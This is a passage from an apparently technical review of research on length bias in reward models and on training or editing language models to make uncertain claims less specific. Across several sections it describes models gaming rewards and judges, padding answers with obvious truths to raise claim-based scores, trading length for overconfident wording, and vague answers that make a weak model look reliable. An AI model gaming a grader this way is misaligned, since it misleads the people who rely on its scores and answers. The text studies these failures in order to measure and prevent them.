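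Dividing by the average length also matters. An earlier method instead measured excess length in standard deviations of the group's lengths, so it heavily penalised a few extra tokens on easy problems, where a model's answers are all about equally long. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, a small model got 60.5% right when trained with the stronger version of that penalty, 87.2% after ordinary training and 88.7% with rescaling.

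For chat, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, without their reasoning mode, against the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They tested the results on AlpacaEval, with length control, and on Arena-Hard-Auto, where a judge model compares answers without any length correction. Each cell gives the score and the average number of tokens:

| Model and training | Arena-Hard-Auto | AlpacaEval |
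|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 77.2 (1,171) | 50.2 (778) |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary GRPO | 90.6 (2,343) | 53.5 (1,670) |
| Qwen3-8B, rescaled | 92.8 (1,178) | 55.8 (765) |
| Qwen3-4B, before | 66.6 (1,139) | 40.1 (737) |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary GRPO | 85.8 (2,374) | 33.9 (1,993) |
| Qwen3-4B, rescaled | 85.9 (1,377) | 44.1 (859) |

Ordinary training doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard-Auto. Rescaling kept them at about their original length and gave a slightly higher score. A judge's preference for long answers can't explain the higher score, since the rescaled model's answers were shorter. For Qwen3-4B, ordinary training raised the uncorrected score by 19 points but lowered the length-controlled score by 6, so length may account for much of the apparent improvement.

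The penalty in these chat experiments was tiny. With α at 0.00133, an answer twice the average length loses only about 0.13% more of its reward than an average one. The penalty probably had an effect because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group, so when all the answers are good, small differences in reward determine which ones are reinforced. Answer length first rose and then fell during training, which would fit this explanation.

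Li and colleagues didn't test rescaling on a claim-based score, and it might not stop padding there. Suppose a model adds eight obvious truths to the guessing answer about Amelia Earhart. The rescaled precision still rises slightly, from 0.50 to 0.52, if all claims are equally long, the group averages 12 claims and α is 0.33. Li and colleagues also didn't measure whether the chat models' answers were true or how confident they sounded.

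### Shorter and more overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues did measure accuracy and confidence, using the same reward model. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on the reward

r − λ · (tokens/100),

where r is the reward model's score. They set λ at 0, 4 or 8 and trained four models at each level, with different random seeds. Training lasted 600 steps and capped answers at 256 tokens. The table gives averages over the four seeds:

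| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Confidence separates right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

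The confidence figures come from TriviaQA, where the model gave each answer along with a probability that it was right. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The last row is the chance that the model stated higher confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence did not help tell them apart.

With a length penalty of λ = 8, answers were 17% shorter than with no penalty. The model was 15 percentage points less accurate on open questions, yet 4 points more confident. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't fall, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have seen no harm. Training without a penalty barely changed accuracy or confidence, which suggests the penalty caused the changes.

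The size of the effect is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 is 29% to 52%, and at λ = 4 the changes in accuracy and confidence were too small to be clear. TriviaQA answers are only a few words long, so a lack of room can't explain the model's loss of accuracy.

Some of the extra errors may have been refusals or malformed answers, which Lamparth and colleagues didn't count separately. At λ = 8, average confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.43, slightly more than the calibration error of 0.41. This gap can't be larger than the calibration error if both figures cover the same answers, so some answers marked wrong may have lacked a usable confidence value.

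### How one bias replaces another

Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. They start from the fact that a reward model relies on several surface features at once, such as length, confident wording and agreement with the user. Each feature is a weak indicator of quality, and the features are correlated with one another.

To remove the length bias, a developer estimates how much the reward depends on length across a fixed set of answers, then subtracts that amount. By construction, the adjusted reward no longer depends on length for those answers, and it depends on the other features as much as before.

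Training then pushes the model towards whatever still earns reward, including those other features. Hedges add tokens, and hedged answers tend to score lower with reward models even without a length penalty. With λ at 8, the penalty for a ten-token hedge is 0.8 points. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of that size means people would prefer the higher-scoring answer 69% of the time, so the penalty alone strongly favours dropping the hedge.

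This explains the rise in confidence better than the loss of accuracy, since deleting "I think" doesn't make an answer wrong. Lamparth and colleagues also didn't test directly whether the reward depended more on confidence after the penalty.

Penalising length can also shift training pressure onto other behaviours. They cite an earlier test in which models trained with Singhal and colleagues' penalty still got worse late in training, this time by refusing too cautiously. A length penalty might also favour agreeing with the user. In 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. But in the Llama experiment, the penalty had no clear effect on how often the model changed its answer when a user objected.

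### Why a fixed set of answers can't reveal it

Lamparth and colleagues sort the results of a correction by what happens to true quality and to the unwanted features that the correction didn't target:

| True quality | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
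| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The category can also depend on which fixed set of answers the developer used to design the correction. They treat that sensitivity as a separate problem.

They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish between success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection, even when the true quality of every answer in the set is known. The proof uses a simplified model in which an answer has three features, which one can think of as length, confidence and true quality. The reward is their sum, and the correction removes length from it.

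In this model, training raises the average of each feature in proportion to its correlation with the features in the reward. Removing length therefore changes average confidence by −ρ(length, confidence)/β and average quality by −ρ(length, quality)/β. Here ρ is a correlation among the starting model's answers, and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from that model. With β at 1, four starting models give four different results:

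| ρ(length, confidence) | ρ(length, quality) | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The rows differ only in the starting model. They share the reward model, the correction and the fixed test set, so any score based on those is the same in every row. If longer answers tended to be less confident, for example because a model hedges at length when it is unsure, removing length would raise confidence, as it did in the Llama experiment.

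The categories count any change in an unwanted feature, in either direction. A correction that made an overconfident model more modest would count as having a side effect, although most users would welcome it.

The proof also relies on a test set that differs from the starting model's own answers. If the set consists of those answers, a developer can reweight them to estimate the effect of training, but the estimate is unreliable when the trained model writes answers that the starting model rarely would.

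A second theorem shows that the categories can be told apart by measuring true quality and each unwanted feature on answers from models trained with and without the correction. This follows almost directly from the categories' definitions. Choosing the measurements is the difficult part. If Lamparth and colleagues had measured quality only with MMLU, they would not have counted the λ = 8 models as harmed. A feature that nobody lists can also change unnoticed, so a clean result rules out substitution only among the features measured.

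They recommend taking at least two different starting models and either training them briefly against the corrected reward or using it to pick the best of several answers from each. Developers should then report changes in length, confidence and agreement with the user alongside correctness.

### Re-testing published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published corrections by having five reward models pick the best of 64 answers to each prompt. One correction fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval prompts, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when all answers were pooled. But the models choose only among answers to the same prompt, and within those groups the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

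The practical effects were mostly small. Length-controlled win rates against the uncorrected choices ranged from 48.2% to 51.2%, although one reward model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The other correction, Fein and colleagues' method, which removes the length signal inside the reward model, did better, winning 51.5% to 54.4% of comparisons for four reward models but only 46.2% for the fifth.

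In a survey of 30 published works on correcting reward biases, Lamparth and colleagues found none with enough evidence to establish success in their sense:

- Five showed a fall in quality in at least one setting. For two of them, the evidence comes from the re-test.
- Twelve reported better answers after training or selection, but didn't measure enough other features to rule out substitution.
- Thirteen didn't isolate or measure the effect of the correction on the quality of the resulting answers.

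None of the twelve measured confidence in the trained models' answers. This missing evidence doesn't show that most corrections fail. One raised the length-controlled win rate from 33.5% to 52.5% with shorter answers, which is hard to dismiss even though length was the only feature it tracked.

### Comparing the two results

Li and colleagues found that models could keep their answers short and still score higher, while Lamparth and colleagues found that a length penalty made a model less accurate and more overconfident. These results are compatible because the experiments measured different things. A judge that favours confident answers could give a high score to a model that had become overconfident, so Li and colleagues' scores could reflect better answers or a switch from length to confidence as a way of gaming the judge. Lamparth and colleagues didn't report how often a judge preferred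 the shorter answers.

The amount of compression also differed. Ordinary training doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers, and rescaling returned them to their original length. Without a penalty, Llama's answers grew only from 192 to 204 tokens, perhaps because of the 256-token cap, so there was little excess to remove. The clear harm appeared at λ = 8, which cut answers to 170 tokens, well below their original length. At λ = 4, which is closer to what Li and colleagues did, answers averaged 188 tokens and the loss of accuracy was small and uncertain. The harm may therefore come from compressing answers too far, rather than from using a subtractive penalty instead of a multiplicative one. The Llama model was also smaller and trained on different prompts.

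To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train the same starting model against the same reward model with no penalty, a subtracted one and a rescaled one. They would need to tune both penalties to give the same final length, once at the model's original length and once well below it, and to repeat each run with several seeds and at least one other starting model. On the trained models' own answers, they would have to measure:

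- accuracy on open questions, with refusals and malformed answers counted separately;
- stated confidence, and how well it separates right answers from wrong ones;
- supported and unsupported claims in long answers;
- how often the model hedges or gives in to a user who is wrong;
- a judge's preference between answers of similar length.

If only the subtracted penalty reduced accuracy at the same length, the formula would be the cause. If both penalties reduced accuracy only when responses became shorter than they were before training, developers could safely remove the length that training adds, but would have reason not to shorten responses further.

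## Making uncertain claims less specific

A length penalty applies to the whole answer, even when the model is sure of some claims and unsure of others. A developer can instead edit only the claims the model is unsure of.

### One doubtful date

In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) asked ChatGPT for the birth date of Mark Bils, a professor at the University of Rochester. Its answers included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. Bils was born on 1 December 1958, so the model had the year right but made up the day and month.

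Suppose a short biography has seven supported claims, and its eighth is "Mark Bils was born on 22 March 1958". An editor could delete that claim, hedge it or back off to the year. With K at 8, and a grader that checks the date and ignores the word "probably", the biography scores as follows:

| Treatment | Eighth claim | Precision | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "born on 22 March 1958" | 88% | 0.88 |
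| Delete | – | 100% | 0.93 |
| Hedge | "probably born on 22 March 1958" | 88% | 0.88 |
| Back off | "born in 1958" | 100% | 1.00 |

Deleting the claim removes the error, but also the year, which the model seems to have known. Making the claim less specific keeps the year and gets the highest score, but "born in the twentieth century" would get the same score even though it omits the year.

The hedge leaves a wrong date in the text. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) points out that when "probably" comes before a full date, the reader can't tell whether the doubt is about the day, the month or the year. Here "probably" also overstates the model's confidence, since three attempts produced three different dates.

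Models don't hedge reliably either. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but a reader who trusted every unhedged answer would still often be misled.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) still make a reasonable case for hedging in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, by calculating how many right answers a model loses if it withholds doubtful ones instead. Suppose a model is wrong 25% of the time, and its confidence is higher for a right answer than for a wrong one in 71% of random pairs, which is typical of published results. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, it would also have to withhold 52% of its right answers. Even if the 71% were 85%, the top of the usual range, it would lose about 28% of them. The authors conclude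 that a model should state doubtful answers and say that they are doubtful, with hedges that reflect its confidence in each answer.

Whether it is better to hedge a claim or make it less specific probably depends on what the reader can do with the answer. One question in the 2024 dataset is who wrote *The Adding Machine*. "Possibly Elmer Rice" gives the reader a name to look up, while "an American playwright" is safer but gives them almost nothing to check. For a date, the year is often all the reader needs. An answer can also do both, as in "born in 1958, possibly in March".

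### Accepting answers at several levels of detail

Most tests of factual knowledge accept only one level of detail, so "1958" may count as wrong when the reference answer is a full date. Yona, Aharoni and Geva built a test that accepts several levels. For the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis, it accepts "Westcliff-on-Sea", "Essex" or "England", in that order of preference. The test has 12,452 questions with an average of 2.9 accepted answers each. A language model wrote the coarser answers, mostly from short descriptions in Wikidata. In a manual check of 124 questions, all of these answers were correct, but 6% of the examples included a trivial one, such as "a music label" for a question that asks which label represents a singer.

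An answer counts as accurate if it matches any level. A separate score for informativeness gives it

exp(−λ · (i − 1)),

where i is its position in the list and λ sets how fast the credit falls. With λ at 0.5, the first three levels earn 1, 0.61 and 0.37.

They also proposed decoding with response aggregation (DRAG) to produce such answers. The model answers the question several times, and a second prompt elicits what the answers have in common, or "I don't know" if they share nothing meaningful. The three dates for Bils would become "1958".

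With ordinary decoding, the language model PaLM 2-M answered about 50% of the questions wrongly. Telling it to say "I don't know" when unsure cut this to about 36%, as did using DRAG. The model declined about 20% of the questions when given the instruction, but only 7% with DRAG, which instead increased its correct but less specific answers from 5% to about 20% of the questions.

DRAG also made some exactly right answers less specific. By a rough calculation from these figures, fully specific right answers fell from about 45% to 37%. The 15 points gained in coarse answers make up for the 8 points lost only if a coarse answer is worth at least about half as much as a specific one. Yona and colleagues report that DRAG improved informativeness as well as accuracy, but that result depends on how much weight they gave coarse answers.

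For rarely viewed subjects, ordinary accuracy fell steeply, while accuracy stayed roughly flat when correct answers at any level of specificity counted. The paper takes this to mean that models have some coarse knowledge of even obscure people. That may be partly true, but the paper concedes that coarse answers are easier to guess. A model can guess "Russia" from a Russian-sounding name without knowing anything about the person.

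### A coarser claim from a hundred answers

DRAG doesn't let a developer say how reliable the answers must be. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, add that control. (Jiang also led the work on CORE, the filter for trivial and repeated claims.) Their method has five steps:

1. Sample. The model answers the question 100 times.
2. Cluster. Another model lists the distinct answers, and a program counts how many of the 100 match each one.
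3. Nest. Starting from the most common answer, the method adds the most similar remaining answers, which gives a series of growing sets, each containing the one before.
4. Describe. For each set, a model writes a claim that fits every answer inside it and none of those outside.
5. Choose. A threshold λ, the same for every question, selects the claim for the smallest set that holds at least λ of the 100 answers.

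Suppose 15 of 100 answers about Bils give 22 March 1958, 75 give other dates in 1958, and 10 give dates in 1957 or 1959. With λ at 15, the method would state the exact date. With λ at 80, it could state "born in 1958", and with λ at 95, "born in the late 1950s".

The third step prioritizes similarity to the most common answer over frequency, so that a short phrase can describe the set. If the most common answer to a question about the date of Brexit is 2020, the method adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 appears in more samples. A short phrase can cover just 2019 and 2020, but one that covers 2016 and 2020 would also include the years between them.

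In the fourth step, the prompt presents the set of answers as the beliefs of a person who may be mistaken. Without that framing, the model writing the claim tended to ignore answers it recognised as false, so the claim no longer reflected the first model's beliefs.

### What the guarantee covers

To choose λ, Jiang and colleagues use a calibration set of questions with known answers. For each possible λ, they test the hypothesis that the error rate is above a tolerated level ε, and they keep only the values for which the data reject it. If R(λ) is the error rate on new questions, the guarantee for a λ chosen this way is

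P(R(λ) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the accepted chance that an unlucky calibration set leads to a bad choice. With ε at 30% and α at 5%, the method has at least a 95% chance of picking a threshold at which no more than 30% of claims are wrong.

This guarantee holds only on average, so the method could get nearly all places right and most dates wrong and still meet it. It also applies only to questions drawn from the same source as the calibration set, so a threshold set on trivia questions comes with no guarantee for medical ones.

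The guarantee also depends on what the grader counts as an error. Jiang and colleagues instructed it to accept any generalisation of the right answer, however vague. It accepts "Something" when the right answer is "Lion", and "Somebody wrote it" when the question is who wrote *The Great Gatsby*. A program that answered "something" to every question would therefore satisfy the guarantee at almost any ε. Under the same instructions, a wrong name fails even if the answer hedges it. Scores from a grader like this can't show that backing off is better than hedging, because its rules already favour backing off.

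The first test used SimpleQA questions, half for calibration and half for testing. Llama 3 8B gave the answers and GPT-4o wrote the coarser claims. Accuracy rose as the claims covered more of the sampled answers. On the test half, accuracy stayed within the guaranteed range and close to its lower end, so the method didn't make claims much vaguer than necessary. But the tolerated error rates ran from 55% to 95%, so the guaranteed accuracy was only 5% to 45%.

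Jiang and colleagues say their approach raises a small model's SimpleQA score above GPT-4o's 38.2%. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because GPT-4o had to give the specific answer, while the small model got credit for a true generalisation that GPT-4o had helped to write.

On 4,289 questions from Natural Questions, a set based on real Google searches, Llama's accuracy started much higher. It again rose as the claims became vaguer and stayed within the guarantee. Simply asking Llama to make its claims less specific worked poorly. Llama tended to replace names with "someone" or "something", and didn't adjust much to the requested confidence level.

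They also trained Llama on the rewritten claims so that it could make claims less specific directly, and tested it on biographies. Some of the results were good. At a moderate level of confidence, "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" became "born in the year 1994". At a higher level, his birthday became "not a typical or common birthdate", which is uninformative. The number of one-day internationals that the cricketer Carl Rackemann played went from 10 to "a positive integer". For the actor Tim Whitnall, the model produced the claim that no information about his birth date was available. The original claim doesn't imply this, so it is a new claim rather than a less specific version.

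### A ladder for each claim

Selective abstraction, a method from Goren and colleagues, applies the same idea to long answers without sampling each one many times. The model writes an answer, splits it into claims, and gives each claim a confidence from 0 to 100. For each claim whose confidence is below a chosen threshold, the model writes increasingly general versions, such as "3 March 1920", "March 1920", "1920", "1920s" and "20th century", and rates its confidence in each. A program then picks the most specific version above the threshold, or drops the claim if there is none. The model rewrites the selected claims as continuous text.

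For the method to work, each version of a claim has to follow from the more specific one before it. In a manual check of 582 steps, 96.2% followed and were less specific, 2.6% changed a different part of the claim, and 1.2% didn't follow. The final rewriting was also fairly faithful, with judge models rating 95.6% of the selected claims as fully preserved and 0.2% as distorted.

A higher threshold makes the answer less likely to be wrong but also less informative, so Goren and colleagues measure the trade-off. *Risk* is the share of claims that Wikipedia doesn't support. *Coverage* is the share of the original answer's information that remains, measured by how much each claim narrows the set of people or things that fit it. Raising the threshold step by step traces a *risk–coverage curve*. The area under the curve summarizes the risk across all levels of coverage, so a smaller area is better.

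In a made-up example, 40% of an answer's claims are unsupported, so both methods start at 40% risk before changing anything. Deleting doubtful claims lowers the risk to 30% at half coverage and 20% as coverage approaches zero. Backing off to less specific claims lowers it to 20% and 10%. With straight lines between these points, the area under the risk-coverage curve is 0.30 for deleting and 0.225 for backing off, which is 25% lower and therefore better.

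Goren and colleagues tested five models on 183 biographies and 76 LongFact prompts. The table compares the areas, multiplied by 100, for deletion and selective abstraction:

| Model | Biographies | Improvement | LongFact | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.64 → 7.49 | 35.61% | 13.99 → 12.50 | 10.65% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.43 → 44.56 | 26.26% | 36.42 → 28.99 | 20.40% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.96 → 59.03 | 16.81% | 32.38 → 27.86 | 13.95% |
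| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 46.99 → 40.31 | 14.22% | 15.79 → 14.02 | 11.25% |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 45.90 → 41.09 | 10.47% | 30.27 → 27.26 | 9.93% |

Making uncertain claims less specific worked better than deleting them in all ten comparisons. The largest relative gain, 35.61%, went to the model with the least risk to remove. gpt-oss-120b gained almost four times as much in absolute terms, but its area on biographies was still high, so making claims less specific helps a model that gets most of its facts wrong without making it reliable.

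There were six other baselines:

- The model revises its whole answer, removing or blurring what it is unsure of.
- It repeats that revision up to four times.
- It revises each doubtful claim separately, without a ladder.
- It writes the answer from the start at a level of detail that fits its uncertainty.
- DRAG, adapted to long answers.
- Chain-of-Verification, in which the model checks its answer after writing it.

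Revising each claim separately came closest to selective abstraction. Selective abstraction improved on it by an average of 7% on biographies and 8% on LongFact, but was very slightly worse for gpt-oss-120b on biographies. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from letting the model make individual claims less specific, with the ladder adding a smaller amount. Revising the whole answer did worse on average, although for gpt-oss-20b on LongFact it had about 2 points less risk at the same coverage.

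Making an answer less specific lowers the risk of error but doesn't always make the answer more useful. Goren and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol compare 100 edited answers with the originals, without labels showing which was which. It chose the edited answer 58 times and the original 21 times, with 21 ties. For GPT-5.2's answers, however, it chose the original in 12 of 20 cases and the edited answer in only 3. The judge often rated the two versions about equally correct and the original more specific or complete. When a model seldom errs, most of the details that editing makes vaguer are probably correct.

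The method also adds time. With reasoning effort set low, an edited answer from gpt-oss-120b took 281 seconds and an unedited one took 109. For gpt-oss-20b, an edited answer took 80 seconds and an unedited one took 8.5.

### What a coarse claim is worth

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, use a simpler ladder with an explicit price on each rung. Their method, compositional selective specificity, gives every claim three options: keep it as written (fine), replace it with one coarser version, or omit it. A separate scorer estimates how well the available evidence supports the fine and coarse versions. The utility of each claim is

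- 1 if it is fine and supported,
- 0.6 if it is coarse and supported,
- 0 if omitted,
- −1 if it is unsupported, whether fine or coarse.

Let p be the probability that the fine claim is supported, and q the probability that the coarse one is. The expected utilities are

fine: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

coarse: 0.6q − (1 − q) = 1.6q − 1.

The fine claim wins over the coarse one exactly when 2p is greater than 1.6q, which means

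p > 0.8q.

The fine claim beats omission when p is above 50%, and the coarse claim beats omission when q is above 62.5%.

Suppose a model is 95% sure that Bils was born in 1958. If it is 35% sure of the exact date, giving the date has an expected utility of −0.30 and giving the year has an expected utility of 0.52, so it should give the year. If it is 80% sure of the date, the date's expected utility is 0.60, so it should give the date. One in five such dates will be wrong, which may be more acceptable in a quiz than in a legal document.

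The factor of 0.8 comes entirely from the weights. If a supported coarse claim earns g and an unsupported claim costs L, the fine claim wins when

p > q · (g + L)/(1 + L).

| Coarse weight g | Cost of an error L | Fine claim wins if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.65q |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.80q |
| 0.6 | 9 | 0.96q |
| 1 | any | q |

The last row applies to F1@K and any other score that gives a coarse claim full credit. A fine claim can't be more probable than a coarser one that follows from it, so its expected score is never higher than the coarser claim's.

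A flat 0.6 is also flawed because it gives every coarse claim the same credit. "Born in 1958" and "born in the twentieth century" would both earn 0.6, so a system using coarse claims to maximise its score would choose those most likely to be true. Ellinger and Groh avoid this for dates by tying the credit to the length of the period. On their logarithmic scale, a thousand-year range earns 0, a century 0.18, a decade 0.36, a year 0.54 and an exact day 1. With the same penalty of 1 for an error, an exact date then has a higher expected score than the year if p is above about 0.77q, and a higher one than the century if p is above about 0.59q.

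### How much backing off added

Huang and colleagues tested their method on the 11,705 claims in GPT-5.4's answers to all 2,280 LongFact prompts. Their main version uses calibration data to set its thresholds. It picks the setting with the highest utility among those that pass a statistical check meant to keep unsupported claims below 10%.

| Method | Claims kept | Supported | Utility per claim |
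|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 11,705 | 92.3% | 0.846 |
| Accept or reject whole answers | 7,365 | 98.3% | 0.607 |
| Delete doubtful claims | 10,823 | 98.8% | 0.902 |
| Back off, fixed thresholds | 10,948 | 99.3% | 0.852 |
| Back off, calibrated thresholds | 11,085 | 98.7% | 0.913 |
| Back off, perfect knowledge of support | 11,056 | 100% | 0.936 |

Calibrated backoff raised utility from 0.846 to 0.913, but deletion alone raised it to 0.902. Deletion therefore accounts for about five-sixths of the gain, and the option of making a claim less specific accounts for the rest.

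According to the published figures, deletion removed 882 claims, of which about 768 were unsupported. Calibrated backoff kept about as many claims in full as deletion did and restored another 262 in less specific form, about 245 of them supported. The difference between the two methods therefore comes entirely from roughly 2% of the claims.

Better estimates of support wouldn't have changed this much. About 900 of the original claims were unsupported, and only about 250 of those had a coarser version that the evidence supported. With perfect estimates, deletion would score 0.923 and backoff 0.936. One likely reason for the small gap is that each claim had only one coarser version, whereas the models that Goren and colleagues tested wrote versions at four or five levels of specificity per claim on average. More levels would give more claims a supported version, though often one with very little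 information. There was also little room for improvement because 92% of the claims in the drafts were already supported.

Backing off worked poorly with fixed thresholds of 0.78 for fine claims and 0.58 for coarse ones. These thresholds are close to optimal for the utility if the support scores are accurate probabilities. But this version made about 2,100 claims less specific, most of them unnecessarily, and barely beat no editing. The scores evidently weren't accurate probabilities, and calibration compensated for this.

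### When the confidence estimate is wrong

All of these methods depend on estimating which claims are doubtful. Goren and colleagues compared three ways of doing this for gpt-oss-120b's biographies. The middle column gives the chance that a supported claim gets higher confidence than an unsupported one.

| Source of confidence | Ranks a supported claim higher | Area under the curve (×100) |
|---|---|---|
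| The model states a number | 0.74 | 44.30 |
| Probability of the claim's wording | 0.69 | 52.29 |
| Probability of answering "True" | 0.35 | 69.42 |

The choice of confidence estimate mattered as much as the choice between backing off and deleting. With the probability of answering "True", the model gave its errors higher confidence than its correct claims, so the method tended to make the correct claims less specific instead of the errors. With the probability of the claim's wording, backing off and deletion both did worse than with stated confidence, but backing off still led deletion by about 27%.

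Even with the best of the three, a confident error stays unchanged. In a biography of the film director George Cukor, gpt-oss-20b gave his birth date as 4 August 1899. At a threshold of 75, selective abstraction sensibly changed this to "the 1890s", but it left his date of death as 11 August 1993, although Cukor died in January 1983. Raising the threshold to 98 removed that error along with 82% of the original information. The remaining text included the vague statement that Cukor "was an older adult" at the end of his life.

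Sampling has the same weakness. If a model gives the same wrong year in 95 of 100 answers, conformal linguistic calibration treats that year as nearly certain. If calibration data show that such errors are common, the method raises the threshold for every question, but it can't identify which confident claims are wrong.

Goren and colleagues also offer a procedure that uses calibration data to set the threshold for a target risk. When they calibrated on part of a benchmark and tested on the rest, the average risk was close to the target. Thresholds set on LongFact controlled risk less well on biographies. The underlying theorem assumes that new claims resemble those in the calibration set, and claims about the same person may well be wrong together.

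### How a weak model can look reliable

Backing off can also make a poor model look good. Ellinger and Groh asked four models for the birth and death dates of well-known people. They then applied a crude rule that cuts every date to one fixed level of specificity, regardless of confidence. They picked each model's level afterwards to maximize its utility, on a scale where an exact correct date scores 100 and an error scores −100.

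| Model | Finest level allowed | Accuracy before → after | Utility before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | Century | 13.8% → 87.1% | −73.5 → 3.4 |
| Ministral 3 3B | Year | 38.4% → 74.5% | −23.8 → 15.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Year | 61.0% → 84.0% | 20.0 → 29.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Year | 50.0% → 83.3% | −2.6 → 29.9 |

LFM, the smallest of the four models and the one that had been wrong most often, has the highest accuracy after the cut but the lowest utility. It achieves that accuracy by naming only the century, which anyone who knows roughly when a famous person lived could do.

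The fixed rule is also a useful baseline for methods that adapt to confidence, which should do better than a rule that ignores it. Ellinger and Groh trained the same four models to choose the level of detail themselves. On dates, all four were less accurate than under the fixed rule. Utility was clearly higher for Ministral (29.6) and Qwen (37.5) and about the same for LFM, but Gemma's was only 15.5, about half its utility under the fixed rule.

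On other kinds of questions, they compared the models' answers with generic ones such as "an author". Under their rule, a correct answer beats a refusal, a refusal beats an error, and the more specific of two correct answers wins. The generic answer won more often than it lost against every model, trained or not, because it was almost never wrong.

Huang and colleagues also warn that vagueness alone could make a weak system seem trustworthy. They recommend reporting the share of claims that are supported together with how much specificity the answer kept and how much of that specificity was supported. For the century-only LFM, such a report would show 87% accuracy, but also that each date carries less than a fifth of the information in a full date.

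## Training models to state only what they know

Selective abstraction and similar methods edit an answer after the model has written it. Training could instead teach a model to choose its claims well from the start, if the training signal reflects what that model knows. A fixed claim target such as K doesn't reflect this, because it is the same for every model.

*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) describes an early version of this approach. The method splits a model's own answers into short pieces, removes the wrong ones and fine-tunes the model on the rest. A developer can make the model more cautious by sampling several answers to each question and training on the correct pieces of one of the worst, or more forthcoming by using one of the best. At the most cautious setting, 87% of Llama 3 70B's statements and reasoning steps were correct across biographies, medicine, mathematics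 and code, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning, but its answers were about half as complete.

### A checklist of what the model can already say

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, build the model's knowledge into the reward. Before training, they prepare a checklist for each of about 13,000 questions:

1. The base model, which has had no training beyond its first stage, answers the question several times.
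2. A second model splits the answers into claims, and a third checks each claim against Wikipedia.
3. A filter removes duplicates and minor facts from the supported claims. For the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, this cut an average of 38 supported claims per question to 11.

During training, a checker marks each fact on the list as consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. If C facts are consistent, X contradicted and M missing, the reward uses

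recall = C / (C + X + M) and listed precision = C / (C + X).

If the list for Amelia Earhart has eight facts, and an answer gets six right, gets one wrong and omits one, its recall is 75% and its listed precision is 86%. If the base model never produced her birthplace, that fact isn't on the list, so omitting it doesn't lower either score.

Listed precision ignores claims that aren't on the list, so a model could invent twenty details without lowering it. To assess those claims too, Li and colleagues trained a copy of the base model to judge whether a claim is true without looking anything up. The truthfulness reward is the average probability of truth that this self-assessment module gives to the claims in an answer. Because the reward needs no searches, it takes 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 for FActScore, though it first requires about 20 hours of preparation.

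Both parts only approximate what the model knows. The checklist can include a lucky guess and may miss a fact that the model recalls only with effort. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) suggests that such facts are common. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer raised GPT-OSS-20B's recall score on TriviaQA from 60.1% to 70.0%. Some of that gain might come from longer answers, since the reward gave half credit to any answer that contained the right one.

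Li and colleagues trained the self-assessment module only on claims that Wikipedia supported or contradicted. Of the roughly 690,000 claims from the 14B model, Wikipedia supported 80%, contradicted 4% and didn't settle 17%. The training data therefore included few examples of the most common kind of doubtful claim, an obscure detail that no source mentions. The module classified 83.5% of claims correctly on a test with equal numbers of true and false ones.

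By the end of training, the module gave claims an average probability of about 95%, while precision on the four benchmarks ranged from 35% to 70%. Part of this gap may arise because the questions differed and the benchmarks count claims without evidence as unsupported, but the gap is too large to treat the module's probabilities as calibrated.

### Why length and quality terms were still needed

In the best version, the reward weights recall and listed precision at one quarter each and truthfulness at one half. Padding can still raise it. If an answer has ten claims that the module rates at 0.70 on average, adding ten obvious truths rated at 0.99 would raise the average to 0.845 and the reward by 0.07.

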